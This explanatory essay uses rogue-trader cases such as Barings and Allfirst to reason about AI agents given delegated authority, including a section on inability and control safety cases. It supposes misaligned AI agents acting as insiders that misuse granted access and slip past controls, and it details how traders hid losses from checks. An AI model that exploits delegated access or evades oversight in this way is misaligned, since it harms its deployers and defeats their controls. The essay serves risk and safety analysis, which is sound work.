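# Rogue traders and authorized insiders as evidence about AI agents with delegated authority

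## How banks delegate authority to traders, and why it matters for AI agents

A rogue trader takes positions outside the terms the employer has set, and usually hides them. Rogue traders are responsible for some of the largest losses ever caused by single employees. One brought down the British merchant bank Barings in 1995, and others cost the French bank Société Générale and the Swiss bank UBS billions in 2008 and 2011. Their employers had already given them authority to trade, accounts on the bank's computer systems and the use of its credit. The losses came from trades that the bank had to honour, not from theft.

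Delegated authority is power that an organisation gives a person or program to act, spend or make commitments on its behalf. An authorized insider is someone who does harm using authority or access they were given. Companies and governments now also delegate authority to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, accounts or credentials. Whether banks' experience can help us understand these agents depends partly on what banks give traders and who checks how they use it.

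### What a trader receives

A trader's mandate states what he or she may do, in which markets and for what purpose. The purpose matters as much as the market. A trader who fills clients' orders in stock-index futures should end the day with little exposure to the index, while a colleague who trades the same futures on the bank's own account takes on exposure deliberately. Someone who sees only the list of purchases and sales can't tell which of them is breaking the rules. European supervisors use the phrase "terms of reference" for roughly the same thing, and the European Banking Authority's *Summary of the public hearing CP35* lists keeping trades in line with them among a bank's internal controls.

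The trader also gets to use the bank's credit. Other banks and exchanges deal with the trader because the bank stands behind the deal, and they don't wait for a second signature. The Federal Reserve's manual for examiners of trading banks, which includes an *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, describes a trade as taking a few seconds and leaving both sides with a firm contract. The bank is therefore already committed when anyone else there reviews the trade.

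The amount that can be owed on a futures contract depends on margin, the cash an exchange requires as security against losses on open positions. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and the buyer does not pay the full value up front. *The Power of Leverage*, a beginners' lesson from the American exchange operator CME Group, puts the usual deposit at 3 to 12 per cent of the contract's value. In its example, a trader buys one contract on the S&P 500 share index at 1,050. Each point is worth $50, so the contract is worth $52,500, about 13 times the $4,000 the trader deposits. If the index falls by 16 points, or 1.5 per cent, the trader loses $800 and the balance drops to $3,200, the minimum allowed. After any further fall, the trader must pay in enough to bring the balance back to $4,000. A fall of 80 points wipes out the original deposit, and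 any fall beyond that adds to the loss.

Now suppose the trader deposits $4 million of a bank's money instead. The position is $52.5 million, and a 20 per cent fall in the index costs $10.5 million. So the cash that a bank hands over does not cap what the trader can lose with it. (Each top-up does leave a trace, since somebody at the bank has to send the money.)

Banks instead set the cap through position limits. A position is the amount of a security, index or contract that a trader holds, and so the trader's exposure to a change in its price. A position limit usually caps the net position, which subtracts opposite holdings from each other, rather than the gross position, which adds them all up. A trader who has bought 1,000 contracts and sold 990 identical ones has a net position of 10 and a gross position of 1,990. Banks have good reasons to manage the net position. The Federal Reserve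 mentions that it gives them a better understanding of their exposure and makes it cheaper to hedge, which means taking an opposite position to cancel a risk.

However, fictitious trades can make the net figure misleading. These are entries for trades that never took place, which a trader makes to offset a real position or hide its result. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts and enters a false sale of 1,000, the net position shows as zero, which is within any net limit, but the bank could still lose money on all 1,000. Only the gross figure, now 2,000, would look odd.

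A hard limit blocks any order that would breach it, while a soft limit only reports the breach to someone. The Federal Reserve does not insist on hard limits. Under its manual, limits "need not be absolute", but traders should get at least oral approval from senior managers outside the trading area before exceeding them, the bank should keep a written record of the approval, and senior managers should deal with repeated excesses. A soft limit works only if somebody independent reads the report, asks about it and has the standing to make the trader cut the position.

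Last, the trader needs a login that can enter new trades and usually correct mistaken ones, which lets the trader write to the bank's own records. The Federal Reserve therefore has its examiners ask whether a bank limits who can use the commands that write or edit data, and whether it reviews those rights periodically.

### Who checks the trader

Under the principle of segregation of duties, whoever makes a transaction must not also record or check it, so banks divide the work of a trade among different people. The front office trades. The middle office, where a bank has one, checks and values the trades, and the back office confirms and settles them. The division varies, and in the Federal Reserve's description the back office typically values the trades too.

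In a simple case, a trader agrees a purchase with another bank and enters the date, the other party, the amount and the price. The back office verifies the details and confirms them with the other bank. Later it arranges payment and delivery. Meanwhile, someone other than the trader works out the official profit or loss by revaluing the position with prices that don't come from the trader. At intervals, staff carry out reconciliations, comparing two independent records of the same transactions and explaining any difference. If the trader's system shows a sale of 500 contracts and the supposed buyer has no record of it, someone has to find out why.

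The person who can explain a mismatch is very often the trader. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, back-office staff should catch errors and bring them to the traders' attention. This is right for honest errors, such as mistyped amounts or late entries, because the trader knows what the entry should have been. But if the trader deliberately made a false entry, the back office is asking the person with a motive to mislead it. A clerk who clears many innocent mismatches a day has little reason to doubt another plausible answer.

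Three layers of oversight, which bankers call the three lines of defence, sit above these daily checks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee of bank supervisors, sets out the current version in *Operational risk* (2026). The first layer is the business's own managers and operations staff, who identify risks, put controls in place and report what goes wrong. The second is an independent risk department, which forms its own view of the risks and challenges the managers' view. Because finance calculates the official profits, it usually works alongside the risk department, although the Committee counts it among the business unit's support functions. The third is internal audit or another independent reviewer, which examines whether the first two layers do their work and whether the risk department is in fact independent.

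Three layers of control give a bank fewer than three separate chances to catch a rogue trader if all three rely on the same records. Once a fictitious sale gets into the books and stays there, the line manager sees a small net position, the risk department calculates a small risk from it, and finance reports a steady profit, all without any error in arithmetic. Reconciliation matters so much because it compares the bank's record with one that the trader did not write. If it fails, the detection lag (the time between the first unauthorized act and its discovery) can last as long as the trader keeps finding explanations.

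### The inability argument

People often argue that an AI system is safe because it couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Developers use this inability argument as part of a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". The argument is attractive because, if it holds, it covers even a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers or deployers did not intend, so nobody has to settle whether the system is misaligned.

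*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the premises for arguing that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies an unrestricted system could use to cause one. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and easier than the strategies, so that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the strategies. The system must fail even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the system has. The system must also not gain the ability while in use. And the red team must be about as good at thinking of strategies as real attackers, or the system itself, would be.

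In one of their illustrations, the catastrophe is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own, the strategy is that they survive and copy themselves on the internet at a profit until they have built up significant funds, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had already defined a threshold of concern partly by whether a system could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to buy more computing power. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) also notes that evaluators commonly count the ability to acquire resources as a dangerous capability. However, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of agents that would pay for their own upkeep, identifies a significant barrier to ordinary banking,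 which is that an agent is not a natural person.

From these materials one can build a reassuring argument: great harm takes large resources, a misaligned agent would have to acquire them, tests show that it can't, so it can't do great harm. The weak premise is that the agent would have to acquire them. Resources that an agent acquires come from its own efforts, while granted resources come from its deployer. Write *A* for what the agent can acquire, *G* for what its deployer grants it, and *H* for what a given harm requires. The tests give evidence that *A* < *H*. Safety requires *A* + *G* < *H*, and no test of *A* gives any information about *G*. (Money, access and computing power don't literally add up, but the omission is the same for each.)

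In the bank cases, *A* was close to zero because no exchange would have let the traders run such positions on their own credit. *G* was the bank's credit. *G* is also easy to underestimate. In the margin example, someone who thinks of the grant as $4 million in cash has granted a position of $52.5 million.

Delegating authority also lowers the skill needed to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a model too weak at hacking to do harm in a skilled person's hands probably can't do harm by hacking on its own either. That seems right about hacking, but an agent that already has a login to the payment system can do harm without hacking anything.

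Clymer and colleagues could answer some of this with their strict definition of inability, which requires that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically be in, even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. A developer who applied this definition fully would have to include the setting in which a company gives the agent its trading account, and would test the agent with access to that account. An argument built this way has no gap, but it is much harder to make, and testing whether the agent can open an account from nothing contributes little to it. For an agent that can only read a calendar, however, *G* is tiny and the ordinary argument may be sound.

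*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a different reason to doubt safety arguments based on lack of access. It notes that developers had so far relied mainly on arguing that their systems were unable to cause harm, and that lack of access becomes a poor basis for this argument as systems grow more autonomous, since a highly autonomous system might gain access its deployer never meant it to have. The rogue traders illustrate a simpler problem, because their banks deliberately gave them access. It is already common to give AI systems sensitive access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks and has authorized staff-built agents to work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

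A developer whose system has been given large resources can still argue that it is safe, but needs what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The developer accepts that the system could do harm if nothing restricted it, and argues that the restrictions prevent that harm. Both kinds of argument remain in use, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for each. The banks relied on control. They knew that a trader with access to their credit could ruin them, and they counted on limits, segregated duties and audits to prevent it.

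### Rogue traders as a reference class

Using the banks' losses as evidence about AI agents means treating them as a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge how likely or how large a new kind of event may be. For example, an insurer setting a premium for a nineteen-year-old driver looks at the claims of other young drivers. That class is good because it has many members, they share the features that affect the result (mainly inexperience), and the insurer also counts the drivers who had no accident. A class is poor when the resemblance is superficial, or when somebody assembled it from the cases that turned out badly.

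Famous rogue traders are known for their enormous losses, so their cases can't be used to estimate how likely traders are to abuse their authority. They leave out traders who broke their limits, made a small profit and stopped, as well as the far larger number who kept to their mandates. Banks made a similar complaint in 2010, when the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) consulted on its guidelines for trading. They objected to the attention given to "the comparatively rare area of rogue trader". CEBS replied that it had deliberately focused on such events in places because they were important drivers of operational risk in trading. The CEBS guidelines warn that these events can threaten an institution's existence. The cases are weak evidence of how often delegated authority goes wrong, but better evidence of how large the loss can be and how controls fail, provided that AI agents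 resemble traders in the respects that matter.

In an essay republished by O'Reilly, Q McCallum argues that AI agents and rogue traders pose similar insider threats, and coins the name "Rogue Operator Threat" for what they have in common. For McCallum, the main difference is scope, since rogue traders work in investment banks while companies of every sort will deploy agents. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) treats Barings as a case of poor delegation, in which the bank failed to separate duties and ignored warnings. He does not see it as an argument against delegating to people or AI agents, but he wants tighter technical controls for agents because they work so much faster than people.

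The comparison of AI agents with insiders in general comes from security specialists. Martin and Mercer (2025), in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and point out that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, though they acknowledge that few real examples had come to light. Pistillo and colleagues add that the usual American definitions of insider risk do not require malice, so an agent's mistakes count as well. They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. This is a strong claim to rest largely on laboratory behaviour, which they concede may not recur once a model is in use.

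## Barings, 1992 to 1995

Barings was more than 230 years old when it collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, its head trader in Singapore, had by then lost £827 million on unauthorized trades. The main British account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Board, part of the Bank of England, finished its inquiry in under five months but lacked some important evidence. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that Leeson had declined to cooperate and that legal obstacles had kept some Singapore documents from the Board (Hansard, 1995). The report is therefore a better source on Barings' conduct than on Leeson's motives.

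### A mandate that grew

When Leeson took charge of Barings Futures Singapore in July 1992, his job was to execute orders that other Barings companies sent him for their clients. Barings made him responsible for both trading and settlement. *Doubling* (2001), Brown and Steenbeek's study of his trading, attributes this to the bank's belief that an office that only executed other people's orders didn't need to separate the two. By early 1993 he was also executing trades for Barings' own account, so that reason no longer applied, but he kept both jobs.

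The new business was arbitrage between the Singapore exchange (SIMEX) and the Osaka exchange. Both listed futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, and their prices sometimes differed slightly. Leeson was to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one at the same time, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. An Osaka contract was twice the size of a Singapore one, so if he bought 1,000 in Osaka he had to sell 2,000 in Singapore. Whichever way the index moved, a gain on one exchange would cover the loss on the other, leaving only the small difference in price as profit. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that Barings' managers regarded this as low-risk because it involved no open positions, meaning positions with nothing to offset them.

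Leeson took open positions anyway. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces many of the inquiry's figures, he reported holding 30,112 Nikkei futures at the end of February 1995, supposedly matched by opposite contracts elsewhere. He actually held 61,039 unmatched ones with a face value of $7 billion, which would gain only if Japanese shares rose. He had also sold 28,034 futures on Japanese government bonds, worth almost $20 billion, a position that would gain if bond prices fell.

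Leeson had no authority to sell options, but he had sold 70,892 of them. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price. Leeson sold calls and puts in pairs with the same fixed price, which traders call a straddle. The seller collects a fee at the start and keeps all of it if the index finishes exactly at the fixed price. If the index moves far in either direction, the seller has to pay the buyer, and the payment can be many times the fee. Most of Leeson's fixed prices were between 18,500 and 20,000, so he needed the index to stay near that range. The fees gave him cash to pay margin on his futures.

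### Account 88888

On 3 July 1992, two days after the Singapore office began trading, Leeson opened account 88888. He described it as an error account, where a trading firm puts small mistakes until it closes them out, normally the same day. Within a week he had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. The account still appeared in a separate margin file that London received, but nobody there analysed the file.

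Leeson used account 88888 to make his authorized business look profitable. One method was the cross trade, in which one exchange member is both buyer and seller, acting for two different accounts. On 26 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 16,276 contracts from Barings' arbitrage account at an index price of 18,210. Leeson's settlement staff then entered the trade in the books as several smaller ones at an average price of 18,378. Each point on a Singapore contract was worth 500 yen, so the extra 168 points gave the arbitrage account a false profit of 1,367 million yen and account 88888 an equal loss. An independent back office could have compared the exchange price with the price in the books, but the Singapore back office took its instructions from Leeson.

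Fictitious trades also helped with the other problem, finding enough cash for margin. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example from the inspectors appointed by Singapore's Ministry of Finance. In it, account 88888 has bought 27,000 contracts and a client has sold 30,000. SIMEX charges margin on the gross total, which is 57,000 contracts. Leeson's staff enter a fictitious sale of 26,000 in account 88888, so that it appears to hold only 1,000. Real sales exceed real purchases by 3,000, so SIMEX infers a short position of 4,000 and charges margin on 5,000 contracts in total. The next morning the staff reverse the entry.

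Both a gross limit and a net limit would have failed in this example. The false sale cancelled the real purchase inside the account before anyone added up the gross position, which reduced the gross figure too.

At the end of each month Leeson also had to remove the account's large debit balance. He replaced it with invented sums that other firms supposedly owed Barings, according to a confidential report to the bank's administrators that Gleeson (1995) drew on in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*. Leeson's staff had standing instructions to shred the office copy of the account's statements and give him the original.

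### How the loss grew

The figures that Barings received and the true ones moved in opposite directions, as the inquiry's reconstruction in *Not Just One Man* makes plain.

| Period | Profit reported (£ million) | Actual result (£ million) | Cumulative loss (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| 1995, to 27 February | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

Closing out the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, compared with group capital of about £350 million. Leeson's managers had proposed paying him a $720,000 bonus for 1994.

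Sources disagree about whether Barings could have survived if it had found the loss at the end of 1994. Shortly before the inquiry's report came out, Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Barings was warned twice about disaster* that investigators had evidence the bank was already technically bankrupt by then. The Reserve Bank of Australia later wrote that the loss might not have brought Barings down. The Reserve Bank's view fits the published figures better, because the £208 million loss was about 60 per cent of Barings' capital.

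On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan. The Nikkei fell from 19,350 that day to 18,950 by the end of the week, which threatened the put options Leeson had sold. Before the earthquake his secret account had no net position in Nikkei futures. On 20 January he bought 10,814 contracts. The following Monday the index fell by about 1,000 points, and he kept buying. He had 27,158 contracts by 27 January and about 60,800 by 22 February. At $7 billion, the position lost around $70 million for every 1 per cent the index fell.

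The loss grew unevenly. In early February Leeson had recovered everything he had lost since the start of the year, but in the last two weeks of the month all his markets moved against him. A quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day. Even accurate monthly or quarterly reporting would have been too slow to stop the last and largest part of the loss.

### The arithmetic of doubling

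A gambler who doubles after every loss stakes 1 on an even-odds bet, then 2 if it loses, then 4, and so on until he wins. After *k* losses in a row he has lost 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*k*−1) = 2^*k* − 1. His next stake is 2^*k*, so a win recovers his losses and leaves him 1 ahead.

This works unless he runs out of money. Suppose he can afford ten bets in a row, and a round ends when he wins a bet or loses all ten. The probability of losing all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and doing so costs him 1,023 times his first stake. In every other round he gains one stake. On average, then, he gains 1,023 stakes and loses 1,023 stakes over 1,024 rounds, so his expected gain is zero.

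His results look much better than that for a long time. If he plays one round on each of 250 working days, his chance of getting through the year without a losing round is (1,023/1,024)^250, or about 78 per cent. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a trader who doubles appears to have investment skill until disaster comes, because his returns are high and steady. A bank that gives more money to traders with good records will tend to give it to doublers too.

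More money makes the eventual loss larger. If the gambler can afford an eleventh bet, ruin becomes half as likely, at 1 in 2,048 rounds, but it costs 2,047 stakes. His expected gain is still zero. If someone stops him after eight losses, he loses 255 stakes, about a quarter of the 1,023 he would lose after ten. The Singapore inspectors estimated that stopping Leeson at the end of January 1995 would likewise have kept the loss to about a quarter of the eventual total, an amount Barings could probably have absorbed.

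A trader who adds to a losing futures position can break even without the price returning to where it started. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 19,000 and another 10,000 at 18,000 breaks even at 18,500. But after the second purchase, each further point of decline costs twice as much as before.

Leeson wrote in his memoir that in 1993 he had been increasingly sure his "doubling up and doubling up would pay off". Brown and Steenbeek looked for this behaviour in market data. If a large trader was doubling a bet on rising shares and falling bonds, trading in Singapore should increase on the day after that bet lost money, but not after it gained. They measured the bet's daily result as the Nikkei return minus the return on bond futures, and found the expected pattern in Nikkei futures trading between November 1994 and the collapse. Each percentage point of loss was associated with about 4,400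 additional contracts the next day, when average daily volume was 20,000 to 35,000. They found no significant relationship after gains, or in the four months before November. Trading in Japanese bond futures did not show the pattern.

This test is suggestive at best, because it uses the whole market's trading and losses explain only about 9 per cent of the variation in the following day's volume. A second, more direct test compared Leeson's own positions with his cumulative results from 26 January 1995 until he left. His position grew as his losses mounted, and he made modest sales only when he was ahead.

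Leeson may instead have been trying to hold the Nikkei up to protect the options he had sold, which would also have led him to buy whenever prices fell. He later defended his trading partly as a way to move the market. If that was the plan, it achieved little. Between the earthquake and his departure, Singapore prices averaged less than one index point above Osaka's, although he could have pushed up both. Either way, he was adding to a position as its losses grew, and the size of the loss depended on how long Barings kept supplying the cash.

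### Why London kept paying

Leeson's funding requests were the best evidence of what he was doing, because he could falsify the Singapore books but not the amount of money leaving London.

If Leeson really had held matching positions, long in Osaka and short by the same amount in Singapore, then when the index fell, Barings would have paid Osaka and received an equal sum from Singapore. Apart from differences in timing and the deposits that both exchanges required, the payments would have cancelled out. Larger positions do require larger margin deposits, but a program that SIMEX used could have calculated how much his reported positions required. *Not Just One Man* notes that London could have run this program and found that he was asking for far more. Any persistent excess meant either that the positions were not matched or that somebody else, such as a client, owed Barings the money.

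London generally believed that clients owed the money Leeson requested. Barings often paid clients' margin first and collected from them later, because time differences could delay their payments. Leeson also said that SIMEX was making "advance" margin calls during the trading day. According to Clarke's statement in Hansard, managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, when clients had put up only about £31 million as collateral. The credit committee never formally considered these loans. The Singapore office had only one outside client of its own, and the rest belonged to London and Tokyo, so a few telephone calls might have established which clients were supposed to have borrowed the money.

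From November 1994 the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum, half for clients and half for Barings' own positions. There was no reason for the two needs to be equal on any given day, and the inquiry thought it "beyond all possibility" that they would be equal on most days. David Hughes, the treasury manager, thought the split could not be right. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the information but blamed poor bookkeeping in Singapore. In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London discovered that someone in Singapore was starting with the total and making up figures to reach it.

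Gleeson reports that the money London had sent but could not match to positions grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £120 million a year later, and to £306 million by 24 February 1995. The first figure is close to the £23 million that Leeson had secretly lost by then. The later figures are well below his losses, presumably because option fees and money from elsewhere in the group were covering the difference. Late in 1994 senior managers gave Leeson and Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, the job of reconciling the client loans.

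In January and February 1995, Barings' London and Tokyo offices sent the Singapore office another $835 million. Just before the collapse, the total funding was twice the group's capital. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on any exposure above 25 per cent of capital, but in 1993 a Bank official had given Barings an "informal concession". The Bank then took almost two years to restore the limit. The Board of Banking Supervision called the concession an error of judgment, though it could not establish whether the delay had contributed to the collapse.

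Leeson's resources were therefore never fixed in advance. Each time London sent the money he requested, he could lose more. Anyone judging by the authority he received in 1992, or even by his cash balance at the start of 1995, would have greatly underestimated what he could do.

### What happened to the warnings

Barings' internal auditors identified the central weakness six months before the collapse. In August 1994 they described Leeson's control of the front and back offices as "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the banks. Jones told them that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all four. Managers also decided against a full-time treasury and risk manager for Singapore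 because they thought there wasn't enough work for one. Nobody in London checked whether the main recommendations had been followed.

SIMEX came even closer to uncovering the account. According to Eisenhammer, it contacted the Singapore office on 5 January 1995 about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin on account 88888. When it got no adequate explanation, it wrote to Jones on 11 January, complaining that nobody could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away and that Barings appeared to be financing a customer's margin in breach of the exchange's rules. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and London did not receive a copy of the letter. The letter named the secret account more than six weeks before officials in Singapore found out about it, which the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings* dates to 24 February. Counting from July 1992, the detection lag was almost 32 months.

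In January the outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, also asked about a missing sum of $75 million or $83 million (accounts differ) that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, supposedly owed Barings. This was one of the invented debts that hid the balance of account 88888, and Leeson showed the auditors a false confirmation of it. Managers heard two explanations. One was that Leeson had arranged an options deal outside the exchange, which would have broken his mandate. The other was that his back office in Singapore had paid this huge sum to the wrong firm by mistake. Senior managers settled on "operational error" and told the bank's risk committee so on 8 February.

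Leeson's profits deserved suspicion much earlier. If anyone can buy in one open market and sell in another, competition should quickly reduce the gain. Yet the chairman, Peter Baring, had concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business". In 1994 the group that included Leeson made five times its planned operating profit, and managers attributed more than 60 per cent of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue to his arbitrage. They assumed the profit came mainly from Nikkei arbitrage, which had supposedly earned $7.4 million, when most of the reported profit, $37.5 million, came from Japanese bonds.

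People outside the bank could see part of the position because the Osaka exchange published holdings every week. Rival traders assumed Barings had offsetting positions elsewhere, because they thought no bank of its size would take such a risk without them. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, asked about the positions. Barings' managers gave the inquiry little weight because they also believed the positions were offset. The bank's market risk committee told Leeson to reduce them, but The Independent, covering the Singapore inspectors' findings, reported that the committee did nothing to make sure he complied.

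The Reserve Bank of Australia partly defends the managers by pointing out that the authorized business itself called for exceptionally large positions, frequent trading and a lot of margin, so each of these could seem normal on its own. That explains why a large request for money might not have alarmed anyone in 1993, but it does much less to explain why the bank kept paying in 1995, after several people had already decided that the figures made no sense.

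### Five lessons, and who was to blame

The Board of Banking Supervision drew five lessons for managers:

- They must fully understand the businesses they manage.
- They must establish who is responsible for each activity and make sure everyone concerned knows it.
- They must segregate duties clearly.
- They must set up controls, including independent risk management, for every activity.
- Top managers and the audit committee must see that somebody quickly fixes any serious weakness that auditors or others find.

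In the Lords debate printed in Hansard (1995), Viscount Falkland compared some of the report's recommendations to a car manual that tells the driver to put the key in the ignition. Clarke said he knew nobody in the City of London who didn't consider the separation of trading and settlement elementary. That is a reason to take the fifth lesson most seriously, since Barings' own auditors had told it to separate the two jobs and a manager had promised that it would.

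The second lesson came from a dispute over who supervised Leeson. Managers in Singapore thought he reported to London on trading. In London, Mary Walz, who ran the equity derivatives business, thought a manager in Tokyo supervised his daily trading. The manager in Tokyo understood that Leeson now reported to London. Leeson had several nominal supervisors, but the inquiry could not find one who had accepted responsibility for his activities during 1994.

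In the Commons, the Labour MP Diane Abbott suggested to Clarke that the "rogue trader theory" was becoming less credible, citing the Board's admission that it could not rule out accomplices. Clarke accepted the admission but answered that the main point was still that Leeson had run both trading and settlement and had systematically concealed his trading from London. In the Lords, Lord Eatwell, who opened the debate for the opposition, argued that the collapse had needed a rogue trader, a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system. The Singapore inspectors put most of the blame on senior managers when they reported in October 1995, and the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* quotes their phrase "institutional incompetence". Some academics have gone further and suggested that managers may have known about the positions and let Leeson raise his bets because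 they saw no other hope of avoiding disaster. That is conjecture, and ordinary carelessness explains the confusion over the funding requests at least as easily.

In 2003, an English court ruled on the Singapore company's suit against its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche. The judge found the auditors negligent over the 1992 and 1993 accounts. But Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* explains that he held their negligence was no longer an effective cause of the losses after April 1994, and that he reduced the damages because the company was itself at fault. BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings* reports that he criticized managers in Singapore and London for continuing to fund Leeson "without any serious attempt" to find out why he needed the money. The company had claimed more than £1 billion and won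 just over £1.5 million.

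## 1995 to 2004, trading separated from bookkeeping

After Barings, the accepted remedy was to keep traders away from the records, so that nobody could run both trading and settlement as Leeson had. In 1998 the Basel Committee made segregation of duties a principle of its framework for banks' internal controls. It also asked banks to identify where one person's responsibilities conflicted and to have somebody independent monitor those areas.

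Two other frauds came to light at about this time, and both had lasted much longer than Leeson's. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, lost $50,000 on a trade in 1983 and tried to win it back. *Accounting for Greed* (Krawiec 2000) reports that by 1995 he had made 30,000 unauthorized trades, about ten every working day, and lost $1.1 billion. Iguchi evaded the cap on losses. A cap on risk would have done little to stop him, because he traded only low-risk US government securities. In 1996 the Japanese trading house Sumitomo disclosed that its chief copper trader, Yasuo Hamanaka, had hidden losses for about ten years.

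Both men started long before the reforms, so their cases can't show whether the reforms worked. Allfirst and National Australia Bank are better tests because both banks gave separate staff responsibility for checking the trades.

### Allfirst, 1997 to 2002

John Rusnak lost $691.2 million trading currencies in Baltimore for Allfirst, the American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB). The main source is Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), usually known as the Ludwig report after Eugene Ludwig, who headed Promontory. The investigators had only 30 days and no power to compel witnesses, and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

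Rusnak had told Allfirst that he was doing a kind of arbitrage, buying currency options when they were cheap, selling when they were expensive, and hedging the difference. In fact he mostly bet on the direction of exchange rates, especially on a rise in the yen. His formal limits were small. He was to stop if he lost $200,000 in a month, and his share of the bank's value at risk (VaR) was limited to $1.55 million.

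VaR is an estimate of how much a set of positions could lose in bad conditions. Allfirst's program generated 1,000 possible sets of market rates, worked out the profit or loss under each, and took the tenth-worst result. Even an accurate VaR of $1.55 million therefore leaves about a 1 per cent chance of losing more. Because the limit applied to a calculated number, anyone who could alter the inputs could stay within it while holding positions of any size, and Rusnak eventually lost about 446 times his VaR limit.

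Rusnak hid his losses with pairs of fictitious trades. Suppose he records selling a yen put option to a bank in Tokyo for $10 million and buying a similar put from the same bank for the same price. The price is high because both options are "deep in the money", meaning that the holder could already exercise them at a big profit. The two payments cancel, so no cash moves. But the option he supposedly sold expires that day, while the one he supposedly bought lasts another month. By evening the sold option has dropped off the books, which now show a $10 million asset that cost nothing and can cover $10 million of real losses. Before that asset expires, he replaces it with a new pair. The false options also seemed to hedge his real positions, which lowered his VaR.

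Anybody who understood options could have seen that these trades made no sense. An option with a month to run should cost more than one that expires today, and no bank lets a very profitable option lapse unused. But Allfirst produced no report of expiring one-day options, so nobody looked at them.

Allfirst required its back office to confirm every trade with the other party. At first Rusnak forged the confirmations. From September 1998 he seldom needed to, because he had apparently persuaded the clerk responsible that a pair of trades with no net payment didn't need confirming. The clerk was probably easier to persuade because confirming them meant telephoning Tokyo or Singapore in the middle of the night.

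Internal auditors could have caught the missing confirmations in August 2000, when they sampled 25 transactions. Only one of the 25 was a currency option, and it was genuine, although about half of the 63 options on the books were false. If they had checked five options, the chance of picking at least one false one would have been about 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97 per cent.

Allfirst's written policy also required the back office to value positions at prices that did not come from the traders. The bank's supervisor, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had raised this issue in 1995, and internal auditors raised it again in 1998. Managers said they had fixed it, but they had done so only for the monthly prices. In 2000 a risk-control analyst wanted to bring in the daily prices automatically from Reuters, the market-data service, and Rusnak offered to supply them from one of his own files.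 The prices then went from his Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and from there to a database that the front, middle and back offices all used.

In July 2000 an analyst in a different department, risk assessment, wrote in her notes that "technically, the trader/s could manipulate the rates". When she asked why the back office didn't get its own prices, she learned that Allfirst wouldn't pay $10,000 for the feed. The following spring she obtained the spreadsheet and found that the rates for the yen and the euro, Rusnak's two main currencies, passed through his computer. The bank stopped routing them that way in October 2001, but nobody checked whether he had manipulated them. AIB's experts later established that he had, to keep his reported losses within the monthly limit.

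The VaR calculation had the same weakness. The employee who was supposed to provide an independent check took some figures from Rusnak's computer, including fictitious trades that Rusnak claimed to have made late in the day. In one three-month period, he used such trades on 52 of the 58 days that AIB sampled, sometimes keeping the same entry for three days in a row. Checking whether the late trades appeared in the next day's records would have been enough to catch this.

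From 1999 Rusnak did most of his real trading through prime brokerage accounts, in which a large bank settles a client's trades with everyone else and the client settles with the bank. His accounts required payment only once a month and no collateral in between, so he had no daily margin calls to explain. In 2001, after auditors and finance staff asked why he was using so much of Allfirst's money, his supervisor, Bob Ray, told him to use less. Rusnak then raised $300 million elsewhere by selling five genuine deep-in-the-money options, which were in effect loans from the buyers, and entered false repurchases to get the debts off the books.

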